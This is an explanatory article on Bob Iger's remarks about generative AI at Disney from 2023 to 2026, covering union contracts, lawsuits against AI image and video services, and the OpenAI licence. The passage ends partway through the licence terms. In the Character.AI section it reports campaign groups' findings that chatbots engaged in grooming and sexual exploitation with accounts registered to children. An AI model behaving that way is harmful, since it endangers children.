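# Bob Iger's public remarks on generative AI and Disney, 2023–2026

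## May 2023: Iger's first answer to investors about AI

Bob Iger was chief executive of The Walt Disney Company from 2005 to 2020 and again from November 2022 to 18 March 2026. Generative AI spread during his second term. This software learns from large amounts of existing material and produces text, images, video or sound on request. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the technology famous, the month Iger returned. Over the next three years, investors and journalists asked him several times how generative AI would affect Disney, and he described it as both a benefit to the company and a threat to its characters and stories.

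Iger started in 1974 at ABC, the television network, which later became part of Disney. After about 15 years as chief executive, he handed the post to Bob Chapek, stayed for a transition and then retired for 11 months. He told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that he was not looking to return when the board began to sound him out, according to Rev's *DealBook Summit 2023 Bob Iger Interview* (2023), a transcript of an on-stage conversation in New York. The plan was for him to return for two years, but by the summer of 2023 the board had extended that to four.

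Disney's main asset is its intellectual property (IP), the legally protected creations it owns, chiefly characters, films and brands. Disney can earn money from a successful character many times over. The second "Avatar" film took more than $2.2 billion in cinemas, then sold as a download, then went to Disney+, the company's subscription streaming service. Iger has also promised an "Avatar" attraction at Disneyland. "Frozen" has its own lands in the theme parks. Makers of toys and clothes pay Disney for licences, which let them use its IP on agreed terms.

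A tool that draws or animates on request could make all of this cheaper to produce. But few companies own as many characters that people would want pictures of, and if the tool has learned from pictures of Marvel's heroes or Pixar's toys, anyone can use it to make new pictures of them without paying Disney.

### The call of 10 May 2023

Disney's executives report results and answer analysts' questions on a quarterly earnings call. According to the official transcript of the 10 May 2023 call, *Q2 FY23 Earnings Conference Call* (2023), neither Iger nor the chief financial officer, Christine McCarthy, mentioned AI in their prepared remarks. Michael Morris, an analyst at the investment bank Guggenheim and the sixth of seven questioners, raised the subject. He asked about Disney's ability to use AI and the threat it might pose to a company with so much IP to protect.

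Iger began by joking that he was looking forward to a time when AI might do earnings calls for him, and maybe do them better. Morris replied that he would use AI to ask the questions, too. The serious part of Iger's answer was about 200 words long, less than half the length of his remarks earlier in the call on Disney's dispute with the state of Florida.

Iger began with the benefits of AI, which he said offered "pretty interesting opportunities" and "substantial benefits". He said Disney was "already starting to use AI to create some efficiencies" and ultimately to serve consumers better, but gave no example. At Disney that spring, "efficiency" generally meant cost-cutting. In February, Iger had announced 7,000 job cuts and $5.5 billion in savings, $3 billion of it from the film and television budget (Buckley, 2023). The job cuts came to about 3% of a workforce of 220,000 (Associated Press,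 2023). On the May call, McCarthy used "efficiency targets" to refer to this programme, and Iger expected to meet or exceed its goal. Nobody on the call connected the job cuts with AI, though an animator listening could reasonably have wondered whether Iger's AI "efficiencies" included job cuts.

The other benefit was "getting closer to the customer", which Iger called a real goal of the company. He didn't explain this either, but he gave some detail two months later in an interview with David Faber (CNBC, 2023). He said that Disney had lacked a direct relationship with its consumers outside its parks, and that Disney+ had launched without a recommendation engine. With AI, Disney could tailor advertisements to particular people and make many versions of the same advertisement. Most of this uses an older kind of AI, which predicts what a person will watch or click on. Only making the advertisements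 requires generative AI. So the gains Iger could describe in 2023 had fairly little to do with generative AI, the technology his lawyers were dealing with at the time.

Iger then told Morris that AI was going to be "highly disruptive" and that it "could be extremely difficult to manage, particularly from an IP management perspective". TheWrap's *Bob Iger Is ‘Bullish’ on AI Prospects at Disney* (2023) misprinted this as "IT management" and interpreted it as a remark about how advanced the technology is, rather than about control of characters such as Mickey Mouse. The official transcript has "IP", which also fits the context, since Morris had just asked about intellectual property. The Stack's *Disney CEO Bob Iger says that Artificial Intelligence is going to be* got it right and explained the likely concern, that AI can generate and animate Disney's protected characters.

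Iger said Disney's legal team was "working overtime already" to come to grips with the challenges, and that Disney was not alone in this, either in its own industry or beyond it. He did not say what the lawyers were working on, but at least two large legal questions were open at the time. One was whether a developer may train a model on protected films and pictures without a licence. The other was how far copyright would protect a character or scene that Disney or another studio made with generative AI. The second question matters nearly as much as the first to a company whose business depends on owning what it makes. It also complicates the "efficiencies", because a cheaper picture that anyone may copy is worth less to Disney.

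Iger was "bullish" about AI overall because he thought it would create efficiencies and better services for customers. But he also saw a lot to contend with that would be "quite disruptive and quite challenging". He was not prepared to be more specific.

Iger's argument was thin. He named two benefits, cheaper operations and better service, and one large danger, losing control of the characters on which Disney's whole business depends. He said the overall balance was positive, but he didn't estimate the size of any of these effects or explain why the benefits should outweigh the danger. However, the technology was new to nearly everyone on the call, and a chief executive who may soon have to sue or bargain with AI companies has good reason not to think aloud in front of them. Investors could fairly conclude that Disney had begun using AI and saw its IP as its main vulnerability.

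### The writers' strike and the titles of "Secret Invasion"

Iger's answer covered consumers, lawyers and other industries. He did not mention writers, performers or anyone else who makes Disney's films and series, even though the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of Hollywood's screenwriters, had gone on strike days earlier, partly over AI. Only McCarthy referred to the strike on the call. She called it "a new development" and left it out of her forecast of spending on films and programmes because nobody knew how long it would last.

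The writers feared that studios would have generative AI write scripts. Actors feared that studios could keep using their likeness, meaning their recognisable face or appearance, for ever unless a new contract prevented it, according to Fortune's *Disney has a task force exploring ‘interesting opportunities’ in A.I* (Confino, 2023). The studios' trade organisation replied that its proposal covered only the film for which the actor had been hired.

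In June the argument over AI spread to one of Disney's own programmes, "Secret Invasion", a Marvel series on Disney+ about the Skrulls, aliens who can look and sound like anyone. The visual effects company Method Studios had used AI to make the opening titles, in which shapes keep shifting, and the director, Ali Selim, thought this suited the story. He called the result "explorative and inevitable, and exciting, and different", in remarks quoted in TVLine's *Secret Invasion's Opening Credits, Created With AI, Cost 'No Artists' Jobs'*.

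Artists were furious that Marvel had used AI to produce the opening credits of *Secret Invasion*. Jeff Simpson, a concept artist who had worked on the series, wrote that he was "devastated" and believed AI to be "unethical, dangerous and designed solely to eliminate artists' careers", according to Government Technology's *Why are artists currently mad at Marvel Studios?*. Jon Lam, a storyboard artist at the games company Riot Games, announced a boycott and called the credits "a slap in the face of artists and the WGA strike", in a post reproduced in Cartoon Brew's *Marvel Used Artificial Intelligence To Produce The Opening Credits Of ‘Secret Invasion’* (2023).

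Method Studios replied that AI was one tool among many and that "no artists' jobs were replaced". Its statement, in GamesRadar+'s *The team behind the Secret Invasion AI titles respond to backlash*, listed the stages of the work: storyboards, illustration, AI generation, 2D and 3D animation, and a final stage that combined the images. The end credits named eight of the studio's employees, including an art director, an animator and an "AI Technical Director". These details show that AI did not make the titles alone, but they are a weaker answer to Simpson, who objected to what the technology is for. The claim about jobs is hard to test without knowing how many people the studio would have needed to draw the same titles by hand.

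Lam's account name included the slogan "CreateDontScrape", a protest against gathering artists' work from the internet to train image generators. Selim did not say which AI tool the studio had used, so outsiders could not judge whether the protest applied to these titles. The artists' complaint in June, directed at a Disney company, was similar to Iger's own worry in May about what AI might do with Disney's characters.

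### July to November 2023

Iger said nothing about the titles when he met Faber in Sun Valley, Idaho, on 13 July. By then the writers had been on strike for more than two months, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was about to join them. WDWNT's *Disney CEO Bob Iger Calls Writer & Actor Strikes 'Disturbing'* (2023) noted that the two unions had not been on strike together since 1960. Iger called the situation "very disturbing". He said he respected the unions' right to seek as much as they could get for their members, and pointed to the industry's deal with the Directors Guild. But he called the strikers' expectations "just not realistic" and said this was "the worst time in the world" to add to the industry's troubles, which he said included the decline of traditional television and an incomplete recovery from Covid.

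After this discussion of pay, Faber asked what Disney would do in the meantime: "Does AI start to write a lot of scripts?" Iger replied that "it" would have a very damaging effect on the whole business. He appears to have meant the strike, not AI, because Faber checked at once ("The strike will") and Iger went on to describe the harm to support services and regional economies. He never returned to the question about scripts, but that is weak evidence of his views, since Faber was half joking and Iger may have been finishing his previous thought. In this long interview on the eve of a double strike, Iger spoke of AI only as a way to sell advertising. The actors' strike took effect at 12:01 the next morning.

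On 8 August Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that Disney had set up an AI task force earlier in the year, before the writers' strike, to develop uses of AI in-house and form partnerships with startups. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ republished the story as *Disney creates task force to explore AI and cut costs*. Disney also had 11 job openings for people with expertise in AI or machine learning, in the film studios, the theme parks and their engineering group, Disney-branded television and the advertising team. Disney declined to comment.

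If the sources had the timing right, the task force already existed when Morris asked his question in May, which gives some support to Iger's claim that Disney had started to use AI. But the story is mostly about study and recruitment and contains no figure for money saved. One source, an advocate of AI within the company, saw a use Iger had not mentioned: controlling the cost of films, which could reach $300 million for a major release. The same source thought that old media companies had to figure out AI or risk obsolescence. The uses discussed for the parks were better customer support and new kinds of encounter. A former Disney engineer cited a small free-roaming robot of Baby Groot, a Marvel character, which used machine learning to recognise objects and find its way around them.

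Making films more cheaply is the efficiency that would matter most to the people on strike, because wages are a large part of a film's cost. On the latest "Indiana Jones" film, for example, more than 100 artists had spent three years making Harrison Ford look younger in the opening minutes, and Disney's effects supervisors publicly stressed how much labour that took.

Disney held its next earnings call the following day, 9 August. Nobody on the call, including Iger, mentioned AI, despite the Reuters story (*Q3 FY23 Earnings Conference Call*, 2023). This time Morris asked whether Disney might be sold to a technology company, and whether it would do better with one technology partner or several. Iger declined to speculate about a sale and did not answer the question about partners.

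His tone on the strikes had changed, however. He told the analysts that nothing was more important to Disney than its relationships with "the creative community", in which he included actors, writers, animators, directors and producers. He said he was "personally committed" to finding a solution. He had not mentioned these people in his answer in May, and he now did so without discussing AI, which many of them feared.

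The cost-cutting went further than Iger had first planned. On Disney's *Q4 FY23 Earnings Conference Call* (8 November 2023), interim finance chief Kevin Lansberry reported that the company had eliminated over 8,000 roles, and Iger raised the savings target to about $7.5 billion.

When Sorkin introduced Iger at the DealBook Summit later that month, he listed AI among the subjects he hoped to cover. Both strikes had ended by then, with contracts that included terms on the use of AI. Sorkin asked about succession, streaming, sequels, sport, activist investors, Florida, Elon Musk and China, but ran out of time before he got to AI. Iger did not raise it himself. The closest he came was saying that Walt Disney "loved technology" and never stood still.

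## 2024 and early 2025: AI as unstoppable, and a promise to creators

On 23 May 2024, six months after telling Sorkin that Walt Disney "loved technology", Iger used the same point to argue for AI at Canva Create. The event was run by Canva, an Australian company whose online software lets people without design training make posters, presentations and videos. Iger spoke with Melanie Perkins, Canva's co-founder and chief executive, and praised the company for adding generative AI tools.

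According to WDWNT, Iger thought that people who worried about AI replacing human labour were looking at it the wrong way. "Don't fixate on its ability to be disruptive," he said. He wanted them to fixate instead on its ability to "make us better and tell better stories", and to reach more people. "You're never going to get in the way of it," he said, adding that no generation had ever been able to stand in the way of technological advancement. He said Walt Disney had found technology "unbelievably powerful" in the hands of a great storyteller.

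Creative workers had some reason to worry about AI. Kell (2024), in *Design software companies are giving AI a redesign*, ranked creative and design work among the fields most susceptible to "massive disruptions" from the technology.

### Iger's stake in Canva

Iger had a financial interest in his host, Canva. Some sources call him an adviser and others a board member, and both appear to be right, for different years. He bought shares in May 2022, while retired from Disney, and became an adviser. Canva did not disclose the size of his stake, according to Joselgina, in *Former Disney CEO Invests in 'Canva'*. That October, a journalist asked him whether he would join the board, and he replied, "I'd rather not comment" (full interview in Hinchliffe (2022), *Ex-Disney CEO Bob Iger explains why he backed Canva*).

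By the time of the speech, Variety was describing Iger as "an investor and board member" of Canva, as quoted in Movieguide's *Bob Iger Tells Hollywood to 'Embrace' Changing Technology, Including AI*. *Canva* (VanSickle, 2024), a chart of the company's management from November 2024, also lists him as a director, as does an April 2025 update, also titled *Canva* (Pasricha, 2025). So he probably joined the board between October 2022 and May 2024, and he was most likely a director when he spoke.

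As an investor in Canva, Iger stood to gain if more people took up AI design tools, so listeners had reason to discount his enthusiasm a little. But he held much the same view before ChatGPT came out. He told Hinchliffe in 2022 that he loved "the use of technology to better an art form" and was looking for companies that combined creativity and technology.

### The argument from inevitability

Iger's case at Canva Create comes to roughly this:

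1. Nobody has ever managed to stop technology from advancing.
2. AI is an advance of this kind, so nobody will stop it.
3. In the hands of good storytellers, new technology makes better stories and brings them to more people.
4. So people in creative work should embrace AI and stop dwelling on the disruption.

The claim about history is too strong. Many countries have banned human cloning, for example. But the claim is plausible for a technology that many competing companies can buy cheaply. If one studio refused to use AI, its rivals could still use it.

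The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. If nobody can stop AI, nobody can avoid the disruption altogether, which seems like a reason to think about it more, just as people who can't stop a river from rising do well to think about floods. Nor does it follow that creators must accept AI on whatever terms a studio offers. A union that can't keep AI out of a studio can still bargain over whose consent the studio needs, who gets credit, what the studio pays and how many people it employs.

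Disney did not treat its own position as hopeless. A year earlier Iger had said that its lawyers were "working overtime" on AI, which is hard to square with advice not to fixate on disruption. Disney also set terms for Canva itself. From 9 August 2024 Canva offered its US subscribers templates and graphics with ten Disney characters, including Woody from "Toy Story", until 30 September. It was the largest branded licensing agreement in Canva's history, according to the Disney news site Laughing Place. Disney could decide which characters Canva's customers used, and for how many weeks. (Iger had an interest on both sides of this deal, as Disney's chief executive and as a Canva investor.)

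Iger made a version of this objection himself. In the same conversation, he told Perkins that Canva should keep its core values and that he did not believe a company must adjust its values when the world changes. If a company can choose what to keep when a new technology arrives, writers and artists can reasonably ask to do the same. Iger nevertheless returned to the argument that AI is inevitable in December 2025, when he defended a deal with OpenAI by saying that Disney would "rather participate" than be disrupted, as Fortune (2025) reported.

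### What the writers and actors had already won

The 2023 union contracts are a good test of the argument because they were in force when Iger spoke and neither bans AI.

If a studio hires a writer to fix a screenplay produced by a chatbot, the writers' contract doesn't let it call the job a rewrite and pay a rewrite fee. AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so the studio must treat the person it hires as the screenplay's first writer, according to WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026). This protects the writer's pay and credit. The studio must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio cannot require them to.

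The contract also sets minimum staffing levels, though not in its section on AI. According to the WGA's summary (2023), once a studio has ordered a series, it must hire at least three writers for six episodes or fewer, five for seven to 12, and six for 13 or more, unless one person writes every episode. These minimums apply even if the studio believes AI would let fewer writers do the work.

For actors, the main issue was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for the union's members, a producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give at least 48 hours' notice and cannot rely on consent in the fine print of a contract. Although the studio legally owns the replica, it must get the actor's consent again before using it in another project or in a way the actor did not agree to. Using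 it in another project usually requires further payment too.

These terms have gaps. The writers' contract does not prohibit studios from training AI, as Good Morning America pointed out at the time. The WGA only reserved the right to argue that the contract or the law forbids training on writers' work. The actors' contract has no rules on how studios must store replicas. If an actor consents to a particular use before a strike, the studio can go ahead with it during the strike.

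The next round of bargaining, in 2026, supports Iger's premise better than his conclusion. By then, no union could have negotiated an outright ban, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. The studios refused to pay the union whenever they used a "synthetic" performer, an AI-generated character who is not a replica of a real actor. But they agreed not to give a synthetic performer a role that a union member could play unless it brings "significant additional value", and to bargain with the union first. The two sides didn't define that phrase, so its effect will depend on how arbitrators interpret it. In June, 91% of the actors who voted accepted the contract, on a turnout of 19%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

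Iger was right that the unions couldn't get in the way of the technology, but they still got a say in how studios use it. Both unions won their original terms by striking for more than 100 days over the disruption that Iger had advised them not to fixate on.

### Do better tools help the people who use them?

Iger told worried creators that better tools make better stories and reach more people. Walt Disney is a fair example. CinemaBlend's *Bob Iger Spoke Out About AI And Invoked Walt's Name* mentions the multiplane camera, which let artists give drawn scenes a sense of depth, and audio-animatronics, which let them create moving figures for the theme parks.

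But critics fear that AI could replace many storytellers entirely, as CinemaBlend notes, and a tool can do that while improving films. Computer animation has almost completely replaced the hand-drawn animation of Walt Disney's day. Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former chairman of Walt Disney Studios, predicted a more drastic change from AI. In remarks quoted by Movieguide, he said that a top animated film took 500 artists five years in his time, and that he thought it would take less than 10% of that within three years. If he is right, Disney's films could get better and reach more people while most of the artists lose their jobs. Cheaper films might also lead studios to make many more of them, which would save some of those jobs. Iger did not make that argument, though it would have been a stronger reply to the artists.

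Under the 2023 contract the WGA negotiated, writers get a bonus if at least 20% of a streaming service's domestic subscribers watch their series within 90 days. The bonus is $16,415 for a one-hour episode on the largest services. Without a clause like this, most of the gain from a bigger audience would go to the studio.

Others at Disney sounded more careful than Iger. Peter Del Vecho, a producer of the animated film "Wish", said the company was taking "a very cautious approach" to AI and liked tools that let artists enhance their own work.

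In August 2024, Iger told ABC before a fan event that almost everything in entertainment had changed in his 50 years in the business except the power of storytelling and people's need for it. *Bob Iger previews D23, shares what's next for blockbuster movies* (Kindelan and Dunn, 2024) presents another of his answers as a comment on technology including AI, though the quoted words do not mention AI. He contrasted images that are "stunning" and "look real" with the parks, where "the reality here is reality". He did not want to lose that, but he thought Disney also had to satisfy younger people who had grown up with such images. If he was talking about AI, he was making a new point, that physical places may become more valuable when anyone can make a convincing picture.

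### March 2025: three commitments

At Disney's annual shareholder meeting on 20 March 2025, Iger called technology "a powerful storytelling tool" in a video message. He appeared with a group of BDX droids, robots that greet visitors at Disneyland and were about to join a "Star Wars" film. He said there had "never been a better time to be a storyteller". The company's long account of the meeting omits his remarks on AI, which he made in answer to a question (The Walt Disney Company, 2025).

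Iger said AI "may, in fact, be the most powerful technology" that Disney had ever seen, according to Planet Attractions' *'AI may be most powerful technology our company has ever seen'* (2025). He said it could help people find and enjoy Disney's entertainment and was already making the company more efficient, though "we're only just beginning to deploy it for those purposes". He had first told investors about such efficiencies nearly two years earlier, and the reports of his answer contain no figure for what Disney had saved.

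Unlike in May 2023, Iger also addressed artists. He said Disney believed in "the power and importance of human creativity" and knew from over 100 years of experience that technology was "a valuable tool for artists", according to exchange4media's *AI the most powerful technology we've ever seen* (2025). He counted both filmmakers and Imagineers, who design the theme parks, among those artists.

Iger said that because AI was developing so fast, Disney was taking precautions to ensure that its IP was protected, its creators respected and its customers "considered and valued". Storyboard18's *Disney bets big on AI* (2025) has the fullest version of this answer.

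Protecting IP is the easiest of these commitments to specify, since the law already defines much of what Disney owns. It could mean stopping developers from training on Disney's films without a licence, or making them block requests for its characters. Disney could report how often it found unlicensed copies and what it did about them.

Respect for creators could mean many things. At a minimum, Disney would have to keep to the two union contracts. But those cover writers and performers, not the concept artist and storyboard artist who were among the artists angry about "Secret Invasion". For artists like them, respect might mean that Disney asks before training a tool on their drawings, or guarantees a number of jobs on each film.

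Disney could also protect its IP without respecting its creators. Studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers depend on them to enforce it. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of Disney and six other companies, asking them to stop AI companies' "theft" of writers' work. A studio could end the unauthorised use by selling AI developers a licence to the same scripts, and the writers might get nothing. The 2026 writers' contract partly addresses this, though it doesn't guarantee payment. Studios must now notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, and the union can ask to discuss payment, according to the WGA (2026).

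For customers, the commitment could mean labelling AI-made material or limiting the personal data Disney uses to tailor advertisements. Disney might also consider better AI recommendations enough to show that it values its customers.

Iger gave no measure for any of the three. At the same meeting he gave numbers for other plans, such as doubling the capacity of Disney's cruise line and investing $1.5 billion in Epic Games, the maker of "Fortnite". Respect is harder to measure, and he was answering a question rather than announcing a policy, but he could have said whether Disney would ask its artists for consent or whether it expected to employ fewer of them. Without that, shareholders and artists could not check whether Disney was keeping its word.

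## November 2025: suing some AI companies while negotiating with others

Protecting Disney's IP was the first of Iger's three March 2025 commitments that the company publicly acted on. In June Disney sued Midjourney, a California company whose software makes pictures from written prompts. In September it sued MiniMax, a Chinese company with a similar service for pictures and video, and sent a warning letter to Character.AI, whose customers chat with AI-powered characters. By November Iger was telling investors about "productive" talks with AI companies he didn't name.

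### Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. No major Hollywood studio had sued a generative AI company before, according to *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025). The studios said that Midjourney had pirated their libraries and was distributing "innumerable" copies of characters such as Darth Vader, Elsa from "Frozen" and Universal's Minions, according to *Disney, Universal Sue AI Image Creator Midjourney for Copyright Infringement* (Insurance Journal, 2025).

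Disney and Universal accused Midjourney of direct infringement, for making the copies itself, and of secondary infringement, for its part in what its customers make. According to IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025), they argued that Midjourney could have prevented the copying by controlling its training data, blocking certain prompts or adding technical protections, and that it had not answered their letters. They asked for damages and an injunction, which Georgetown Law thought could force at least a temporary shutdown of the whole service.

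Horacio Gutierrez, Disney's chief legal officer, summed up the case against Midjourney as "piracy is piracy". The phrase also appears in the complaint, which calls Midjourney "a bottomless pit of plagiarism". Iger's own remarks about AI companies that year were much milder than the lawyers' language.

Midjourney replied in August 2025 that its software learns patterns and techniques from its training material, as an artist does, and makes each picture from scratch. It also said it couldn't police its tens of millions of users, who included the studios themselves, and relied on copyright owners to report problems. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* describes both defences.

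Warner Bros. filed a similar suit against Midjourney in September 2025, and the court combined it with Disney's. Judge John Kronstadt gave the parties until 19 August 2026 to try private mediation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kronstadt order for Disney v. Midjourney to private mediation* (2025). As of mid-October 2026, the case was still going, and the court had not decided whether Midjourney infringed anything.

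In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to throw out the claim that it contributed to its customers' infringement. It relied on a March Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability in a case about the internet provider Cox. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

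That motion was still pending when a magistrate judge approved terms on 29 September for handing over Midjourney's training data. The company must give the studios' lawyers and experts a complete copy of the pictures and videos used to train its video software and versions 4 to 8 of its image software. A named person must swear that nothing is missing, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios should then be able to check which of their films the software was trained on, instead of inferring it from the pictures it generates.

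### MiniMax and Character.AI

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax on 16 September 2025. They said it had trained its service, Hailuo AI, on their films and then put their characters in its advertisements, some of them through paid partnerships with Instagram users. MiniMax marketed the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", and the studios said it continued after they sent a letter telling it to stop. They asked for MiniMax's profits, damages of up to $150,000 per work and a permanent injunction, according to Leader Publications.

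The advertisements make this case easier than the one against Midjourney in one respect. Midjourney can argue that its users decide what to draw, but the studios say MiniMax itself chose Disney's characters to promote its product.

Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the suit on 22 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). MiniMax had argued that American courts had no power over it, but the judge disagreed because the company had applied to register its name as a trademark in the United States. He also found it plausible that Hailuo AI "readily produces infringing images when prompted", according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The studios' own lawyers had generated the samples he relied on. At this stage he only had to decide whether the studios' allegations,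 if true, would amount to infringement, so the studios still have to prove them.

The suit has affected what MiniMax offers Americans. In August 2026 it released H3, a video model that people can download and run on their own computers, but the standard licence excludes the United States. MiniMax attributed this to its "ongoing generative video copyright litigation with major Hollywood studios". Americans can still use H3 on MiniMax's servers, where the company can apply its own copyright controls, or apply for a separate licence. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that nothing stops Americans from downloading the model anyway.

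Disney sent Character.AI a letter alleging that chatbots impersonating characters from Disney's own films, Pixar, "Star Wars" and Marvel infringed its copyrights and trademarks. It demanded that the company stop immediately and asked for written confirmation. The news service MLex had a copy by 18 September 2025, and the letter became widely known when Axios reported on it at the end of the month.

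Disney was worried about its reputation as well as lost fees. Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, had reported that chatbots on the service engaged in "grooming and sexual exploitation" in conversations with accounts registered to children. Disney said this was "extraordinarily damaging" to its reputation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

Character.AI removed the characters, so Disney got its main demand without going to court. Character.AI said that its users had made all the chatbots and that it wanted to "partner with the industry and rightsholders", as quoted in TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*.

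### The call of 13 November 2025

Iger did not mention AI in his opening remarks on the November earnings call. He raised it when Robert Fishman, an analyst at the research firm MoffettNathanson, asked how subscribers would be able to use Disney+ as "a portal to all things Disney", including the parks. According to the official transcript, Disney's *Q4 FY25 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Iger took up Fishman's phrase and said that AI in particular made such a portal possible. He said Disney+ could sell goods and draw people to the company's parks, hotels and cruise ships. He also saw a "huge opportunity" for games, through Disney's investment in Epic.

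He then announced that AI would let subscribers "create user-generated content" and watch what others had made, "mostly short form". Unlike most of the uses he had described in 2023, this one depended on generative AI. He didn't say when the feature would arrive, which characters people could use, who would own the videos or who would check them.

David Karnovsky of JPMorgan, who had the last question, noticed that Iger had spoken about generative AI mainly as a feature of Disney's own apps. Karnovsky asked about the "opportunity or risk" of licensing Disney's IP to the new video-making services, and about using generative AI to cut production costs.

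Iger said Disney had held "some interesting conversations" with AI companies about licensing, some of them "quite productive". He called it "imperative" to protect Disney's IP, and said the company also wanted to use the AI companies' technology to engage consumers. He hoped that either the whole industry or "a company on its own" would reach an agreement.

Studios had a pressing reason to negotiate with AI companies. In late September, Axios noted, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI would use copyright holders' material in Sora, its new service for making short videos from written prompts, unless they opted out. If a studio did nothing, its characters could appear in Sora videos without its consent.

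Iger's answer on costs was much vaguer. He saw opportunities for "efficiency and effectiveness" in:

- the production process
- dealings with employees and guests
- office work
- collecting and analysing data
- streaming, which he ranked "above all else"

Iger mentioned production only in passing, although Karnovsky had asked about it directly. He again gave no figure for savings and did not address jobs. For office work, he referred back to the chief financial officer, Hugh Johnston, but Johnston had not mentioned AI on the call. Johnston had spoken of "a bit of savings" on overheads from combining two streaming businesses.

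Putting streaming first makes commercial sense. The business had earned $1.3 billion in operating income that year, after losing $4 billion three years earlier, and Johnston had just told Fishman that higher margins would come from growth rather than cost-cutting. Iger wanted AI to make the service "more sticky", so that fewer people would cancel. New features for subscribers were also easier to discuss in public than cheaper films, because they were less obviously a threat to animators' jobs.

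### How the lawsuits support the licences

Disney's lawsuits complement its negotiations. If Midjourney can offer Darth Vader without paying Disney, another AI company has little reason to pay for him, and one that did pay would have to compete with unlicensed copies. In their complaint against Midjourney, the studios allege that the company interferes with their licensing, Radel-Cormann reported.

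A lawsuit makes it risky to use Disney's works without a license. At the maximum of $150,000 per work, infringing 100 works would cost MiniMax $15 million, before its own legal fees. That risk can influence a negotiation even if Disney hasn't won in court. By the time of the call, no court had ruled on whether either company infringed.

Iger ended the call with a more familiar dispute. Disney's channels were off YouTube TV while the two sides argued over the price, and he said it was "imperative" to get a deal that reflected their value. Disney can withhold a television channel until somebody pays for it, but once an AI model has learned to draw a character, Disney has to sue or threaten to sue.

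Licences could also help Disney in court. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", and judges consider, among other things, whether the copying harms the market for the original. A studio that sells licences to AI companies can argue that it loses sales when others copy its work without one. The argument is somewhat circular, because AI companies only need licences if the law requires permission, but it is easier to make when the studio has a real buyer.

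The lawsuit may require Disney to tell Midjourney's lawyers more about its use of AI than Iger told investors, because Midjourney has requested information about how the studios use AI themselves. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some of this information but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. *Midjourney presses studios for broader AI discovery in copyright case* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that in August Kronstadt questioned those limits and suggested that the studios' AI work could bear on licensing markets and fair use.

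Licensing also gives Disney more reason to enforce its rights. In its letter to Character.AI, Disney complained that users would "falsely believe that Disney has licensed these characters", according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). That mistake is easier to make once Disney has licensed its characters to some AI services. Disney agreed to license characters to OpenAI a month after the call, but the deal later collapsed.

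The three cases suggest that Disney objected less to AI than to companies that wouldn't stop when asked. Disney sued Midjourney and MiniMax, which the studios say had ignored their letters. Character.AI removed the characters and, at least at that point, avoided a suit.

### Would user-made videos cheapen the characters?

Disney+ sells access to films and series that Disney has chosen and approved. If any subscriber can make a video of Elsa, most of the results will probably be dull and some will be crude. These videos could make the good material harder to find and might make Elsa seem less special. Many viewers are children, whose safety was a large part of Disney's complaint against Character.AI.

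Nobody on the call put this objection to Iger. He came closest to answering it when he told Karnovsky that Disney was seeking to "protect the value of our IP and of our creative engines" in its talks with AI companies. He didn't explain how Disney would do that on its own service. He seems to have thought that people who make things with Disney's characters become more attached to them.

He had some evidence for a weaker claim, that characters can appear in a great many places without people tiring of them. Earlier in the call he said that retail sales of products featuring Stitch, the blue alien from "Lilo & Stitch", had passed $4 billion in the 2025 financial year. The remake of the film was also the highest-grossing Hollywood release of the calendar year so far. However, while Disney can approve a toy's design before the toy goes on sale, its staff could hardly review every subscriber's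 video.

Disney could limit the damage by keeping the videos in a separate part of the app, or by offering only a few characters and settings, much as it did with Canva's templates in 2024. It could also use automatic controls. In their complaint, the studios say Midjourney could have prevented infringement by controlling prompts and adding technical protections, even with tens of millions of users. If that is right, Disney should be able to keep crude videos of Elsa off Disney+, though it is harder to judge whether a video is crude than to recognise Elsa. If Disney tried and failed, Midjourney's lawyers could cite the failure as evidence that policing users is hard.

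## December 2025 to 2026: the OpenAI licence and its collapse

On 11 December 2025, four weeks after Iger told investors about "productive" talks with AI companies, Disney announced a three-year licence with OpenAI. It would let people use Sora to make short videos of Disney's characters. OpenAI dropped Sora the following March, six days after Iger stepped down as chief executive, and the deal ended with it.

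### The terms

The licence covered more than 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and "Star Wars", along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings, according to Disney's announcement. Users would type a request, and Sora would return a short, shareable video. ChatGPT would make still pictures of the same characters. The companies expected both features to start in early 2026. Disney+ would show a selection of the videos.

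The companies excluded actors' likenesses and voices from the licence. Users could choose Mickey Mouse, Simba or Darth Vader, whose mask hides the actor. For characters who appear with an actor's face, such as Han Solo, the licence covered only "animated or illustrated versions".

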